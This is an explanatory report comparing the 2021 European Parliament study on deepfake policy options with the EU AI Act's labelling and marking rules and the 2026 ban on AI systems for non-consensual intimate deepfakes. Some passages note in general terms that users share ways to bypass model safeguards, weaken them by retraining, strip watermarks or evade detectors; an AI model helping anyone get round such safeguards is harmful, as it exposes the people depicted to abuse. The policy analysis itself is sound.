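# Policy options for deepfakes in the European Parliament study co-written by Jutta Jahnel, compared with the EU AI Act

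## What is the five-dimension framework, and what was Jahnel's part in it?

A deepfake is a video, image or sound recording made or altered with artificial intelligence so that a person seems to say or do something they didn't. The word combines "deep learning", a branch of machine learning, with "fake". It dates from 2017, when an anonymous Reddit user posted pornographic videos with the faces of Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson and other celebrities, and published the code so that others could do the same. Phone apps soon let anyone use simpler versions of the technique. Film studios, satirists and medical researchers use the same tools, so a general ban would also stop a lot of harmless work.

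The European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) commissioned a study of deepfakes for the Parliament's members. *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (van Huijstee, van Boheemen et al., 2021), published in July 2021, sets out 35 policy options. It sorts 32 of them into five "dimensions" of a deepfake's life: technology, creation, circulation, target and audience. The other three are general measures for institutions. Three months before the study appeared, the European Commission had proposed the law that became the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act's transparency rules, in Article 50, began to apply in August 2026, so the options can now be compared with the law that followed.

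### Who wrote the study, and how

Seven researchers from four institutes wrote the study. Mariëtte van Huijstee, Pieter van Boheemen and Djurre Das worked at the Rathenau Institute in the Netherlands. Linda Nierling and Jutta Jahnel were from the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS), part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany. Murat Karaboga was from the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research, and Martin Fatun was from the Technology Centre of the Czech Academy of Sciences. The Rathenau Institute coordinated the study, and Jahnel coordinated ITAS's contribution, according to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's press release *Deepfakes* (2021).

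ITAS's project page, *Tackling Deepfakes in the new AI Legislative Framework*, lists Jahnel as project leader and makes ITAS's planned contribution fairly clear. ITAS took on the social, ethical and legal aspects of deepfakes, which covered their effects on individuals, on sectors such as social media and on public trust in information, as well as the related policy options. The published study does not assign chapters to individual authors, so its policy options must be treated as joint work rather than as Jahnel's own proposals. Jahnel gave her own view in ITAS's October 2021 news item *Deepfakes*, where she called deepfakes a serious threat to science and democracy because both depend on reliable evidence. Since February 2026 she has headed a project on the people whom deepfakes harm, according to an ITAS news item from that month, also titled *Deepfakes*.

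The team first searched databases for scientific articles from 2019 to 2021, collected 35 reports from public bodies, companies and non-profit groups, and looked through the online forums where makers of deepfakes meet. They then interviewed nine experts, six in January 2021 and three in March and April. The first six included Giorgio Patrini, co-founder of the deepfake research company Sensity, and Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation WITNESS. The later interviews dealt with regulation and were with a strategist at Europol (the EU's police agency), a solicitor and a legal researcher. In May, three outside reviewers commented on the draft options.

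The Commission published its draft AI Act on 21 April 2021, after eight of the nine interviews had taken place. The study's comments on particular articles of the draft therefore rest mostly on the team's own reading, with the reviewers as a check. The team interviewed nobody from a social media company, although seven of the options would put new duties on platforms. The authors do not overstate what their list can show. They present every option that emerged from their work, mention drawbacks where they saw them, and do not rank the options. The study does not commit the Parliament, since STOA publishes such work as background material and leaves responsibility for the content with the authors.

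### What counts as a deepfake, and whom it harms

Van Huijstee and colleagues define deepfakes as "manipulated or synthetic audio or visual media that seem authentic". The media must also feature a person who appears to say or do something they never said or did, and must be made with AI techniques such as machine learning. The definition does not depend on intent, so it can cover a television parody as well as a fraudster's phone call in a cloned voice.

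The definition excludes a fake video of a burning building, because no person appears in it. The team knew that the same tools could make such videos and limited the scope on purpose. The definition also excludes the well-known clip of the American politician Nancy Pelosi that someone slowed down to make her seem drunk, because that took no AI. Karaboga (2023), in the later book chapter *Die Regulierung von Deepfakes auf EU-Ebene*, kept the definition but suggested that it might need widening to include, for example, invented natural disasters. The Commission's draft of April 2021 was already wider on this point, for it covered objects, places and events as well as persons.

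The researchers divide the possible damage into three kinds:

- **Psychological harm** includes bullying, defamation, intimidation and "sextortion", which is blackmail with sexual images.
- **Financial harm** includes fraud, identity theft and the manipulation of share prices. In one case a caller with a cloned voice posed as a chief executive and got a British energy firm to send money to a Hungarian bank account.
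- **Societal harm** includes damage to elections, courts, science, the news media and national security, and a general loss of trust.

The kind of evidence behind these entries varies. Pornographic deepfakes were already common in 2021. Sensity estimated that 90 to 95 per cent of all deepfakes were non-consensual pornography, and that about nine in ten of those targeted women. The societal harms were largely forecasts, as the team acknowledges, and the experiments they cite on political deception had mixed results. Tom Dobber and colleagues showed 278 people a deepfake of a Christian Democrat politician and found that it could damage the politician's standing. Soubhik Barari and two co-authors found that deepfakes could make people believe in events that never happened, but no more often than false text or audio did.

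Aengus Collins's earlier scheme, published in 2019, combined kinds and levels of harm in a single grid. Van Huijstee and colleagues separated the two because one deepfake typically does harm at several levels at once. They describe a cascade in which harm usually starts with the person shown, and can then spread to that person's family, employer or party, and finally to society. Society can be harmed by one well-aimed deepfake, by the accumulation of many, or by people's knowledge that deepfakes exist. In Gabon, for example, a video of President Ali Bongo appeared after he had been out of public view for months, and a rumour that it was a deepfake helped to set off a failed military coup.

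### From one journalist's case to five dimensions

The framework grew out of three scenarios, the most detailed of which involves a pornographic deepfake. An investigative journalist has written about a corruption scandal involving several politicians. A friend tells her that a pornographic video of her is circulating online. It shows her face on someone else's body. The story is fictional, but the team note that something very similar happened to the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub in 2018.

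She suffers humiliation, fear and a damaged reputation. Her family may share the fear, and her newspaper may lose readers who no longer trust her. If such attacks drive journalists out of public debate, the public loses people who hold politicians to account. Karaboga, who uses a similar example, states more explicitly than the original that whether the harm spreads that far depends on how often such fakes appear, how serious their content is and what state the society is already in.

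The person who made the video used software supplied by a company or a programmer, and footage from an existing film with its own performers and producer. A platform carried the video, and the platform's users watched it and shared it. The team found that under the law in 2021 only the perpetrator was liable, and perpetrators often hide their identity so well that neither the police nor the platform can find them. Yet the video does more damage when the tool makes it convincing, when many people share it and when the platform lets them. If lawmakers cannot reach the perpetrator, they can still act on the tool, the platform or the public, and can help the victim directly.

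These points of action roughly match the five dimensions. The maker of the tool belongs to the technology dimension, the perpetrator to creation, the platform to circulation, the journalist to the target dimension, and the people who view and share the video to the audience dimension. But users who share the video are also part of its circulation, and the producer of the original film fits no dimension and has only a claim under copyright law. The creation dimension also covers more than perpetrators. It includes satirists and film studios, who may have nothing to hide and can be expected to follow rules.

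Annex 3 of the study, which lists the questions for the second round of interviews, names only four dimensions and omits the audience dimension. It pairs each of the four with a field of law: technology with the coming AI rules, "perpetrator" with cybercrime, circulation with the rules for digital platforms, and target with data protection and copyright.

### Why rules for the technology alone would not suffice

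ITAS ran the project under a title that mentions only the new AI legislation. In the study, van Huijstee and colleagues conclude that such legislation is not enough by itself, and they give three reasons.

One is that other techniques give the same result. Three-dimensional animation can already produce very realistic footage of a person, and some programs combine it with AI. The study also describes a video call in which European parliamentarians mistook a man for Leonid Volkov, chief of staff to the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The press reported a deepfake, but the man was probably a lookalike. The deception worked, yet neither a law on AI nor the study's own definition would have covered it.

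Another reason is that much of the harm depends on distribution. A fake meant to sway public opinion has no effect until people see it, and the policies of broadcasters and internet platforms affect how many do. Jahnel also made this point in her own name in the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release. It is the strongest of the three reasons for the framework because it identifies other parties on whom a law could place duties. It applies less well to blackmail, where the threat to release the video may be enough.

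The remaining reason is that a legal definition is hard to draft. Whether a video "seems authentic" depends on the viewer, since someone who knows the speaker or the background to the story may recognise a fake that convinces everyone else. A legal duty based on apparent authenticity therefore has to specify whose impression counts. It is just as hard to predict which software people will use for deepfakes, since the risk lies largely in how the software is used. The difficulty of defining a deepfake remains when lawmakers regulate platforms instead of tools, because a platform that must find or remove deepfakes needs to know what counts as one.

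The team still call rules for the technology necessary, and six of their options belong to the technology dimension.

### The options and the laws they were meant for

The study mainly considered three EU laws, two of them still drafts. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by risk, from practices it would forbid, through "high-risk" systems with strict requirements, down to systems it would leave unregulated. It allowed deepfakes, but Article 52(3) required their users to label them. The Digital Services Act (DSA), proposed by the Commission in late 2020, dealt with online platforms, covering how they moderate content, how people can report illegal material and how users can appeal. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was already in force. It applies because a deepfake of a living person uses personal data, such as a face or a voice, and the maker needs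 a legal basis for that. In practice, this means either a legitimate interest, such as satire, or consent from both the person whose face appears and the person in the original footage.

| Dimension | Options | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 6 | Classify deepfake technology as high-risk |
| Creation | 9 | Ban deepfakes in political advertising |
| Circulation | 7 | Oblige platforms to have detection software |
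| Target | 7 | Set up support for victims in each member state |
| Audience | 3 | Invest in media literacy |
| Institutional measures | 3 | Collect data on deepfakes systematically |

For every option, van Huijstee and colleagues also name the law or level of government that could take it up. Seven options go to the AI proposal, seven to the DSA, and four to the GDPR or the European board of data protection authorities. The other 17, nearly half, go to national governments, research programmes, schools, diplomats and companies, and include all three audience options. Comparing the list with the AI Act alone would therefore test only a fifth of the options against the law the authors meant them for.

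The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (2021), a four-page briefing with the same title as the study, lists fewer options than the study, 30 in total, under the same headings. It merges several of them, such as economic sanctions and diplomacy, and omits the call for further research. It also turns one question for debate into a measure. The study proposes a "critical discussion" of whether platforms should lift their users' anonymity, given the dangers to activists and whistleblowers, but the briefing's heading is "Lift some degree of anonymity".

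## Which labelling duties did the study propose, and which did the AI Act adopt?

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained one rule written for deepfakes, Article 52(3). It required anyone who used an AI system to make images, sound or video to disclose that the content was artificial if it "appreciably resembles" existing persons, objects, places or events and would wrongly appear authentic. The duty did not apply where a law authorised the use for fighting crime, or where the use was necessary for freedom of expression or the freedom of the arts and sciences.

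Van Huijstee and colleagues thought the draft's labelling rule could be a first step, but raised five objections. It placed no duty on the makers of deepfake tools and gave no guidance on what a label should say or look like. Its exceptions were so broad that many deepfakes might stay unlabelled. They also read Article 71, on penalties, as leaving open whether a breach was punishable. Malicious users who post anonymously could ignore the rule without being found. The AI Act as adopted at least partly meets most of these objections, but does least about anonymous users.

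### Marking by the makers of the tools

To fill the gap on tool makers, the study suggested requiring providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, to build labelling features into their products. Lawmakers adopted a related but different duty in Article 50(2), under which providers must ensure that the output of their systems is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Such a mark is a signal for software, such as a hidden watermark, whereas a label is a notice that people can see or hear.

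The duty is wider than the study's option because it covers synthetic images, audio, video and text whether or not anyone could mistake them for the real thing. But it does not require providers to offer a labelling feature. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary compliance guide drafted by independent experts, makes a function for adding visible marks optional. A provider can therefore comply fully and leave customers to make their own labels.

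The Code, published on 10 June 2026, sets out how providers should mark content. Its drafters concluded that no single technique is good enough for most content that people can spread online, so signatories must normally use two. The first is metadata, a record attached to the file which states that AI made or altered the content. The provider digitally signs and timestamps this record so that later tampering can be detected. The second is an imperceptible watermark in the picture or sound itself, which is hard to remove and serves as a backup if the metadata is lost. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. A provider may use a different technique, or only one, if it can prove to the authorities that the result is at least as good.

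Minor editing is exempt from the marking duty. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026, give red-eye removal and noise reduction as examples. A system that replaces a face or imitates a particular person's voice must mark the result.

### What counts as a deepfake

The duty to label is narrower than the duty to mark and falls on deployers, whom the 2021 proposal called users. Under Article 50(4), they must disclose that a deepfake is "artificially generated or manipulated". Article 3(60) defines a deepfake as an image, sound recording or video made or altered with AI that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and that a person would wrongly take to be authentic or truthful. The Act therefore covers a realistic AI video of a burning building, which the study's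 definition left out because it was limited to people. Neither definition covers fakes made without AI, such as the slowed-down Pelosi clip.

In its guidelines, the Commission stretches the definition further by counting a subject as "existing" if it could plausibly exist, so a lifelike picture of an invented person qualifies. This suits the aim of preventing deception, but it is a generous reading of the word. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

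Van Huijstee and colleagues had warned that whether content seems authentic depends on the viewer. The European Commission says deployers should consider everyone they can reasonably expect to reach, including children, older people and others with little knowledge of AI. Content that would mislead these groups may count as a deepfake even if the average viewer would see through it. The deployer's intentions do not matter. Photorealism makes content more likely to count as a deepfake but is not decisive. An AI image of two real footballers outside a stadium is a deepfake, while one of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not.

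This test works well as long as a video stays with its intended audience. But deployers do not have to consider how third parties might spread it further, and a clip that visitors to a comedy site recognised as fake may fool people who receive it in a chat group.

### What the label looks like

The study discussed what information a label must give and whether labels should be standardised. It leaned towards a standard, because viewers would then know what to look for. Article 50(5) of the AI Act requires a "clear and distinguishable" notice, no later than when a person first encounters the content, in a form that meets the applicable accessibility rules for people with disabilities. It does not prescribe any wording or symbol.

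According to the guidelines, a notice buried in a menu or in the terms of use does not qualify. Each new viewer counts as a first exposure, so a label on the original post does not help people who see the video elsewhere without it. A video should carry the notice at the start, and again later if viewers are likely to join partway through. Deployers cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark, because viewers would need software to find it.

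The Code adds rules on the design and placement of labels. The European Commission's question-and-answer page on the Code, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, also describes an optional EU icon in three variants. The standard label that the study favoured therefore exists, but viewers will learn to look for it only if enough deployers use it.

### Satire, art and edited text

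The final law is close to the study's position on exceptions. Van Huijstee and colleagues had questioned whether a satirical video or a work of art would be less valuable if viewers knew it was a deepfake. Article 50(4) no longer exempts such works. If a deepfake is part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it, but in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work".

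The Commission interprets "evidently" strictly. A film with a digitally rejuvenated actor qualifies, but a teleshopping video with simulated customers does not. The ordinary labelling rule applies to works that both inform and entertain. The Act keeps the exception for law enforcement. It also keeps part of the exception for science, but in a different place, Article 2(6), which excludes AI systems built and used solely for scientific research, and their output, from the whole Act.

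Lawmakers also added a duty, absent from Article 52(3), for deployers to disclose AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Deployers are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission expects the review to include at least fact-checking, so correcting the grammar is not enough. The exemption is lost if AI is used to rework the substance after the editor has approved the text. The exemption covers only text, so a newspaper must still label a deepfake photograph that appears beside an exempt article, even if an editor has approved the photograph.

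### One satirical video under the rules

Suppose a comedy studio uses a commercial video generator to make a realistic clip of a serving minister thanking taxpayers for a bridge that does not exist.

The company that sells the generator marks the clip by embedding the signed metadata and the watermark, and it provides a way to check for them. The studio labels the clip, because it decided to use the system and how to use it. Its animators have no separate duty, and neither does a television channel that only broadcasts the finished clip.

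The studio must then apply two tests that are hard to meet together. The clip is a deepfake only if some foreseeable viewers could take it for real, but the lighter rule applies only if viewers can plainly see that it is satire. Under the guidelines, the studio should consider the clip's style, where it appears and what the audience expects. The lighter rule therefore seems to fit mainly clips whose joke is obvious but whose footage could still pass as genuine. The studio might show a small version of the EU icon in a corner during the opening seconds, which would meet the timing requirement in Article 50(5) without spoiling the joke. The label would not make the clip lawful in other respects, so the minister could still rely on data protection law and on any national right to control the use of a person's image.

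Small changes to the facts lead to different duties:

| Change to the case | Marking by the provider | Labelling |
|---|---|---|
| The minister flies over the parliament like a bird | Yes | None, because the scene is physically impossible and misleads nobody |
| The studio presents the clip as part of a factual news report | Yes | Ordinary label |
| A private person makes the clip and posts it for fun | Yes | None |
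| A freelancer regularly earns money from such clips | Yes | By the freelancer, with the lighter rule if the satire is evident |
| A human impressionist plays the minister, without AI | None | None |

### Fines, and the people they miss

Under the Act, authorities can fine a company that breaches Article 50 up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher of the two amounts, or the lower for small and medium-sized firms. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone who suspects a breach may complain to them. The study team had pointed out that the AI proposal left penalties in doubt, but none of the study's options for the proposal called for a fine.

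A fine can deter only people who have a duty and whom an authority can identify. Article 2(10) exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and one of the European Commission's examples is people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. None of the study's five objections concerned this exemption. In the study's example of a fictional journalist, Article 50(4) would not require a label if the person who made the pornographic video acted out of private spite, whatever other laws the video broke.

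Marking partly makes up for this, because the provider must mark the output whoever the customer is. In the guidelines' example of a deepfake for a family Christmas card, the sender need not label it, but the provider must mark it. An investigator who finds such a mark in an abusive video at least knows that AI was involved.

But people who intend harm can try to remove the mark, or choose a tool that never adds one. According to IPTC (2026), a technical standards body for the news industry, the Code calls for terms of use that forbid customers from deliberately removing metadata, but a contract is unlikely to deter someone who is already committing blackmail. Free and open-source AI systems are subject to Article 50, but separate open-source components, such as a model that others can build into a system, are not. A person who assembles a generator at home can easily leave out the marks.

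The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) listed the requirements for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, among four weak points in the Code's second draft. The final Code, which model makers can sign voluntarily, encourages them to help companies that build on their models to comply. That helps companies that want to obey the law but does little about users who don't. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since gone beyond transparency by prohibiting AI systems for intimate deepfakes made without consent.

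### Should detection tools be public?

As one option, Van Huijstee and colleagues suggested limiting the spread of advanced detection technology, because makers of deepfake software who know how the newest detectors work can adjust their products to escape them. The later law took the opposite approach. The researchers called the option controversial because, if only the police, for example, had the tools, everyone else would be unable to recognise a fake.

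Under Article 50(2), by contrast, it must be possible to check a mark. The European Commission expects providers to make detection available to the people who may see the content, with human-readable results. It wants them to use public industry standards that any third party can adopt, ideally in software that runs on the user's own device. Where no such standard exists yet, as with watermarks, providers may use their own tools for now if these work with other providers' tools. The Commission's Code allows one restriction that resembles the study's idea. Providers may limit the detector for plain-text watermarks to verified experts, but the reason is that such watermarks can be less reliable.

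The word "detection" covers two different techniques, which reduces the conflict between the study and the Act. The study was mainly concerned with forensic software, which searches for traces of forgery such as visual flaws or inconsistencies between frames. A forger who has the software can learn to avoid leaving those traces. Detection under Article 50(2) can rely on a mark that the provider added deliberately, and the Code makes forensic detection optional. The study's concern still partly applies, since anyone with a public detector can use it to test whether they have removed a watermark. But the mark is meant to let ordinary people check what they see, which they cannot do if the detector is secret. A more serious weakness is that a mark detector cannot identify a deepfake that was never marked. Forensic software is still needed for those deepfakes, and the study reports that even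 simple changes to how a deepfake is made can sharply reduce the software's reliability.

### Proving that a recording is genuine

As an alternative to labelling fakes, the study suggested systems that help people verify genuine material. For instance, a camera or publisher could watermark an authentic video or register where a file came from. The team warned that such systems could endanger journalists and whistleblowers and create needless obstacles for citizen journalists. A record that proves where a video came from may also reveal who filmed it. Once audiences expect such a record, they may distrust genuine footage from someone who could not safely supply one.

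The AI Act does not require anyone to authenticate real recordings. Providers may use provenance records, which document a file's origin and later changes, as one way of marking AI content, but they need not keep a full history. The Code encourages signatories to add more information about origin but does not require them to. IPTC takes this as a reference to standards such as C2PA, a widely used format for signed provenance records.

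Privacy was another of the four points on which WITNESS criticised the second draft in April 2026. It objected that the measure on the main route to compliance did not mention privacy, and argued that the GDPR was not enough protection because people disagree about which parts of signed metadata are personal data. The final Code partly addresses this. Signatories who add richer metadata should leave out privacy-sensitive details unless they are strictly necessary or the user asks for them. In those cases, signatories must follow data protection law and should preferably store the details separately. Under the guidelines, providers should also not process information about the creator of content in order to mark it. These safeguards reduce the danger that the study described, but the Code still relies on data protection law to determine what counts as personal data, which WITNESS considered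 unsettled. WITNESS had also wanted stronger rules on keeping the chain of provenance records intact, but those records remain optional.

### Start dates and signatories

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, providers whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December to meet the marking and detection duties. Deployers got no extra time to meet their labelling duties. Deepfakes made before 2 August do not need a label, but older AI-generated text does if someone publishes it after that date without human review.

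By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the Code, according to the European Commission's signature page (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the part for providers and 219 the part for deployers. The providers included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The image-generation company Midjourney and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs were not on the list.

Companies that do not sign the Code must still obey the law. The European Commission expects them to show compliance in other ways, for instance by comparing their own measures with those in the Code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. Signatories may also receive a lower fine if they break the law. As the Commission insists, the Code formally creates no obligations beyond the Act, but it becomes the practical standard for non-signatories too when authorities expect them to measure themselves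 against it.

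## What did the study propose against abusers who ignore labels, and for their victims?

A label helps only if a deepfake harms by deceiving people and its maker is willing to add one. Van Huijstee and colleagues note in their conclusions that neither condition holds for non-consensual pornography. Such a video can harm the person it shows even when viewers know it is fake, because they still see her face on a naked body, and malicious makers can leave the label off or remove it. The team therefore also listed stronger measures against tools and makers, and measures to help the people shown.

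Labels can fail outside pornography too. In *Rechtliche und gesellschaftliche Herausforderungen und Potenziale von Deepfakes*, a report for the German parliament, Madeira and Albrecht (2025) describe a video from August 2025 in which Indonesia's finance minister seemed to speak of teachers with contempt. It carried the watermark of Veo, Google's video generator, so viewers could have recognised it as a fake. Many shared it anyway, and it reportedly helped inflame violent protests.

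### Which uses should the law forbid?

One option in the technology dimension was to clarify which deepfakes the AI Act prohibits. Article 5 of the 2021 proposal banned AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their weaknesses in harmful ways. The team thought that some deepfakes met these conditions, such as those that could incite violence. But Article 52(3) specifically named deepfakes and required only a label, so it was unclear whether Article 5 could also apply to them.

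In the creation dimension, the researchers suggested banning certain applications outright, such as non-consensual pornography and political disinformation campaigns. They considered a ban on all deepfake technology disproportionate, and warned that even a narrow ban would be "accompanied by a deterrent effect with regard to freedom of expression". For example, a satirist who is unsure what the ban covers may drop a lawful video.

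The AI Act as adopted in 2024 did not name deepfakes among its prohibited practices, but Article 5(1)(a) forbids systems that use deliberately deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. That might cover some deepfakes, but an authority would have to prove both the distortion and the likely harm. Lawmakers did not clarify whether the Act prohibits deepfakes until July 2026, and then only for sexual material.

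### The ban on AI systems for intimate deepfakes

In the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, which have applied since 2 December 2026. The first covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The second covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material. The second has an exception for people with a defence under national law, such as police officers investigating a crime or testers checking a system's safeguards.

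Labelling an image does not exempt it from either prohibition. An absurd setting doesn't exempt it either, because "realistic" refers to the person, not the scene. A lifelike nude of a real politician on the moon would be covered, although a harmless picture of her there might need no label under Article 50. Cartoons and physically impossible bodies are not covered.

The ban does not cover every system that could produce such material. It applies to providers in two situations:

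- The system's intended purpose is to produce it.
- Such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards".

The safeguards must reliably prevent the output, even when users try to misuse the system in foreseeable ways. The provider must also keep correcting misuse that it observes or that others report. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, give examples of safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering prompts and results. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

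Whether the ban covers a general image generator depends entirely on this test. An app sold for undressing people in photographs is banned because of its purpose. It could stay on the market only if it had a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the people shown.

Deployers break the ban only if they use a system in order to make the prohibited material, so accidental results do not count. The Omnibus also left the Act's exemption for purely personal use unchanged. A teenager who uses an app to undress a classmate in a photograph for fun therefore appears to fall outside the ban on use, although the app's provider is still covered. The ban mainly makes the tools harder to get, and many of the people who use them have to be dealt with under criminal law.

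Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). That is more than twice the limit for breaches of Article 50.

According to the recitals, the ban is a justified limit on free expression because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented. This largely addresses the study's caution, but providers that fear a large fine may also block lawful nudes in art or medicine.

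### Open-source developers

In April 2026, before the final text existed, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the planned ban but worried about its effect on open-source AI. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief for the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, they argued that no developer can guarantee that nobody will bypass the safeguards, and that users share methods for doing so in online forums. They wanted the ban to apply only to systems without adequate safeguards. If someone removes a model's safeguards and builds an app on it, they said, that person should be liable, not the original developer.

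The final text largely follows this advice. It exempts systems that need significant technical modification before they produce the material. Under the recitals, corrective measures must be reasonable for the way a system is released, with open-source releases as the example. But the law does not define "significant". Someone who downloads a model may be able to weaken its safeguards with a little extra training, and it is unclear whether that would be significant enough for the exemption to protect the developer. Developers also cannot recall downloaded copies, so correcting misuse may mean little more than improving the next version.

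The Commission may settle some of this in guidelines. It is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027, according to the Swedish news item *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (Techkoll, 2026).

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann of AlgorithmWatch wanted tools that edit recordings of real people to always obtain those people's consent, except for art and satire. Under the Omnibus as adopted, only systems intended for intimate material are expected to have a consent procedure.

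### High-risk status

Another option in the technology dimension was to class deepfake technology as high-risk by adding it to Annex III of the AI Act. Providers would then have had to assess risks, keep documentation, arrange human oversight and use high-quality data. Van Huijstee and colleagues thought this was easy to justify, since deepfakes can affect fundamental rights and safety, which was the Commission's own criterion. The Commission's draft listed the software that police use to detect deepfakes, but not the software that makes them.

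Lawmakers did not take up this option. Annex III does not list deepfake generators, and the Omnibus did not change the list, though it postponed the duties for listed systems to 2 December 2027. The safety-measures test in Article 5 partly serves the same purpose, since providers must consider misuse before they sell a system, but it covers only sexual material. The provider of a voice-cloning service that criminals use for fraud must mark its output, but faces no similar test of whether it did enough to prevent the fraud.

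### Political advertising

The study's creation dimension includes a proposal to ban deepfakes in political advertising and communication. The team worried mainly about deepfakes combined with micro-targeting, in which a campaign sends different messages to small groups chosen by their personal data. They wanted the Commission to consider the ban as part of its European democracy action plan, announced in December 2020.

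Since October 2025, the law that followed, Regulation (EU) 2024/900, has required political advertisements to carry a notice saying that they are political and who paid for them. It also limits the use of personal data to target them online, a practice that had worried the study team. It does not ban deepfakes, and leaves those in advertisements to the labelling duty in Article 50 of the AI Act.

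Evidence since 2021 gives some support to that choice. Madeira and Albrecht report that observers found many political deepfakes in election campaigns but no sign that they had clearly influenced the results, although experts still warn of a slow loss of trust. Political parties in the Netherlands, Denmark and Switzerland have agreed on voluntary rules for AI-generated content. A complete ban would also cover a party's harmless or openly satirical clips, so the free-expression objection is stronger here than for non-consensual pornography.

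### Criminal law

Among its options on the creation of deepfakes, the study also suggested that member states check whether their criminal law needed new offences. German law, for example, prohibited spreading a deepfake that violated someone's personal rights, but not making one. The study also mentioned that some American states make it an offence to impersonate a person with intent to "harm, intimidate, threaten, or defraud".

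The EU addressed sexual deepfakes in Directive (EU) 2024/1385 on violence against women and domestic violence, which member states must turn into national law by 14 June 2027. Article 5 requires them to punish anyone who makes such material without the consent of the person shown and then publishes it, if this is likely to cause serious harm. It also covers threats to do so in order to coerce someone, as in blackmail. Madeira and Albrecht expect the directive to close a gap in German law, but as worded it does so only for material that the maker publishes.

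The gap in German law is clearest when someone puts an adult woman's face into a pornographic video. Section 201a of the Criminal Code protects people against intrusive pictures, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers fabricated ones. The rules on pornography restrict its distribution, but do not depend on whether the adults shown have consented. Violating a person's right to their own image is an offence, but the victim must file a complaint, and prosecutors can leave her to bring the case herself. Many victims report that the authorities do little.

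The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, has proposed a new offence of violating personal rights through digital forgery. The maximum penalty would be two years in prison, or five if the maker publishes the forgery or violates the most intimate part of a person's life. The offence would cover more than sexual material, which makes it similar to the impersonation offence that the study mentioned. But it would belong to the same class of offences that prosecutors can leave victims to pursue themselves, so it might not end the reluctance to prosecute that victims complain about. The bill has been before the German parliament since August 2025.

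In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, KIT (2026), Jahnel said that there are many rules on making and spreading deepfakes, but that in practice they are "often too generally formulated and thus inadequate for prosecuting abuse". She added that perpetrators often remain anonymous and that victims never report many cases.

Madeira and Albrecht's findings on sexual deepfakes support Jahnel, but they are not an independent check, because her own institute runs the office that published their report. Christoph Busch and Jan Oster, who wrote the legal opinion Madeira and Albrecht rely on, are more favourable to general rules. They think German law is well prepared because it protects interests such as privacy whatever technology an offender uses. They see enforcement as the main problem for civil claims, since deepfake makers may live abroad or use false names, and platforms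 do not always hold the data needed to identify them.

The two views are more compatible than they seem, because a civil court can apply a general right to a new kind of injury, while a criminal court may punish only what a statute clearly covers. General wording is therefore a bigger obstacle to prosecutors than to a victim who sues for removal or damages. More precise offences would help prosecutors, but would not help them identify who made the video.

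### Foreign states and anonymous users

European courts cannot reach some deepfake makers even when investigators know who they are. In one of the study's scenarios, a foreign intelligence service makes a video in which European health ministers seem to admit holding back vaccines, and spreads it through fake accounts. The team concluded that existing rules would not be enough against such an attack.

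For these cases, the creation dimension includes diplomacy and international agreements under which states would refrain from using deepfakes. If diplomacy fails and investigators can trace a deepfake to a state body, the EU could impose economic sanctions. The study calls only for debate on online anonymity. One possible approach is to make users identify themselves before they upload certain content.

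### Help for the people shown

The target dimension addresses victims who have rights but can seldom use them. They may not know which law applies or whom to approach, and van Huijstee and colleagues doubt that victims in severe distress should have to pursue the offender themselves. The study proposes that each member state set up a support body or give the task to an existing one. This body would offer psychological help, ask platforms to remove the video, help identify the maker and assist with civil or criminal proceedings. It would also record how often deepfakes occur.

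Directive 2024/1385 takes up part of this idea by requiring member states to provide specialist support for victims of the offences it covers, including those committed online. In Germany, Madeira and Albrecht still listed specialised advice centres as an option in 2025 and noted that the centres would need enough staff and money.

Three other options would strengthen data protection. The study proposed that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, check whether those authorities had the resources to deal with deepfakes. The board should also publish guidelines on how the GDPR applies to deepfakes, including how it relates to free expression.

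An example from the German report shows why guidance would be useful. A podcaster uses AI to create an interview in the cloned voice of a well-known businesswoman. Under the GDPR, she can demand deletion and damages even though she never spoke the words. But her claim may fail if the podcaster can rely on a journalistic interest, and someone has to decide how far that interest extends.

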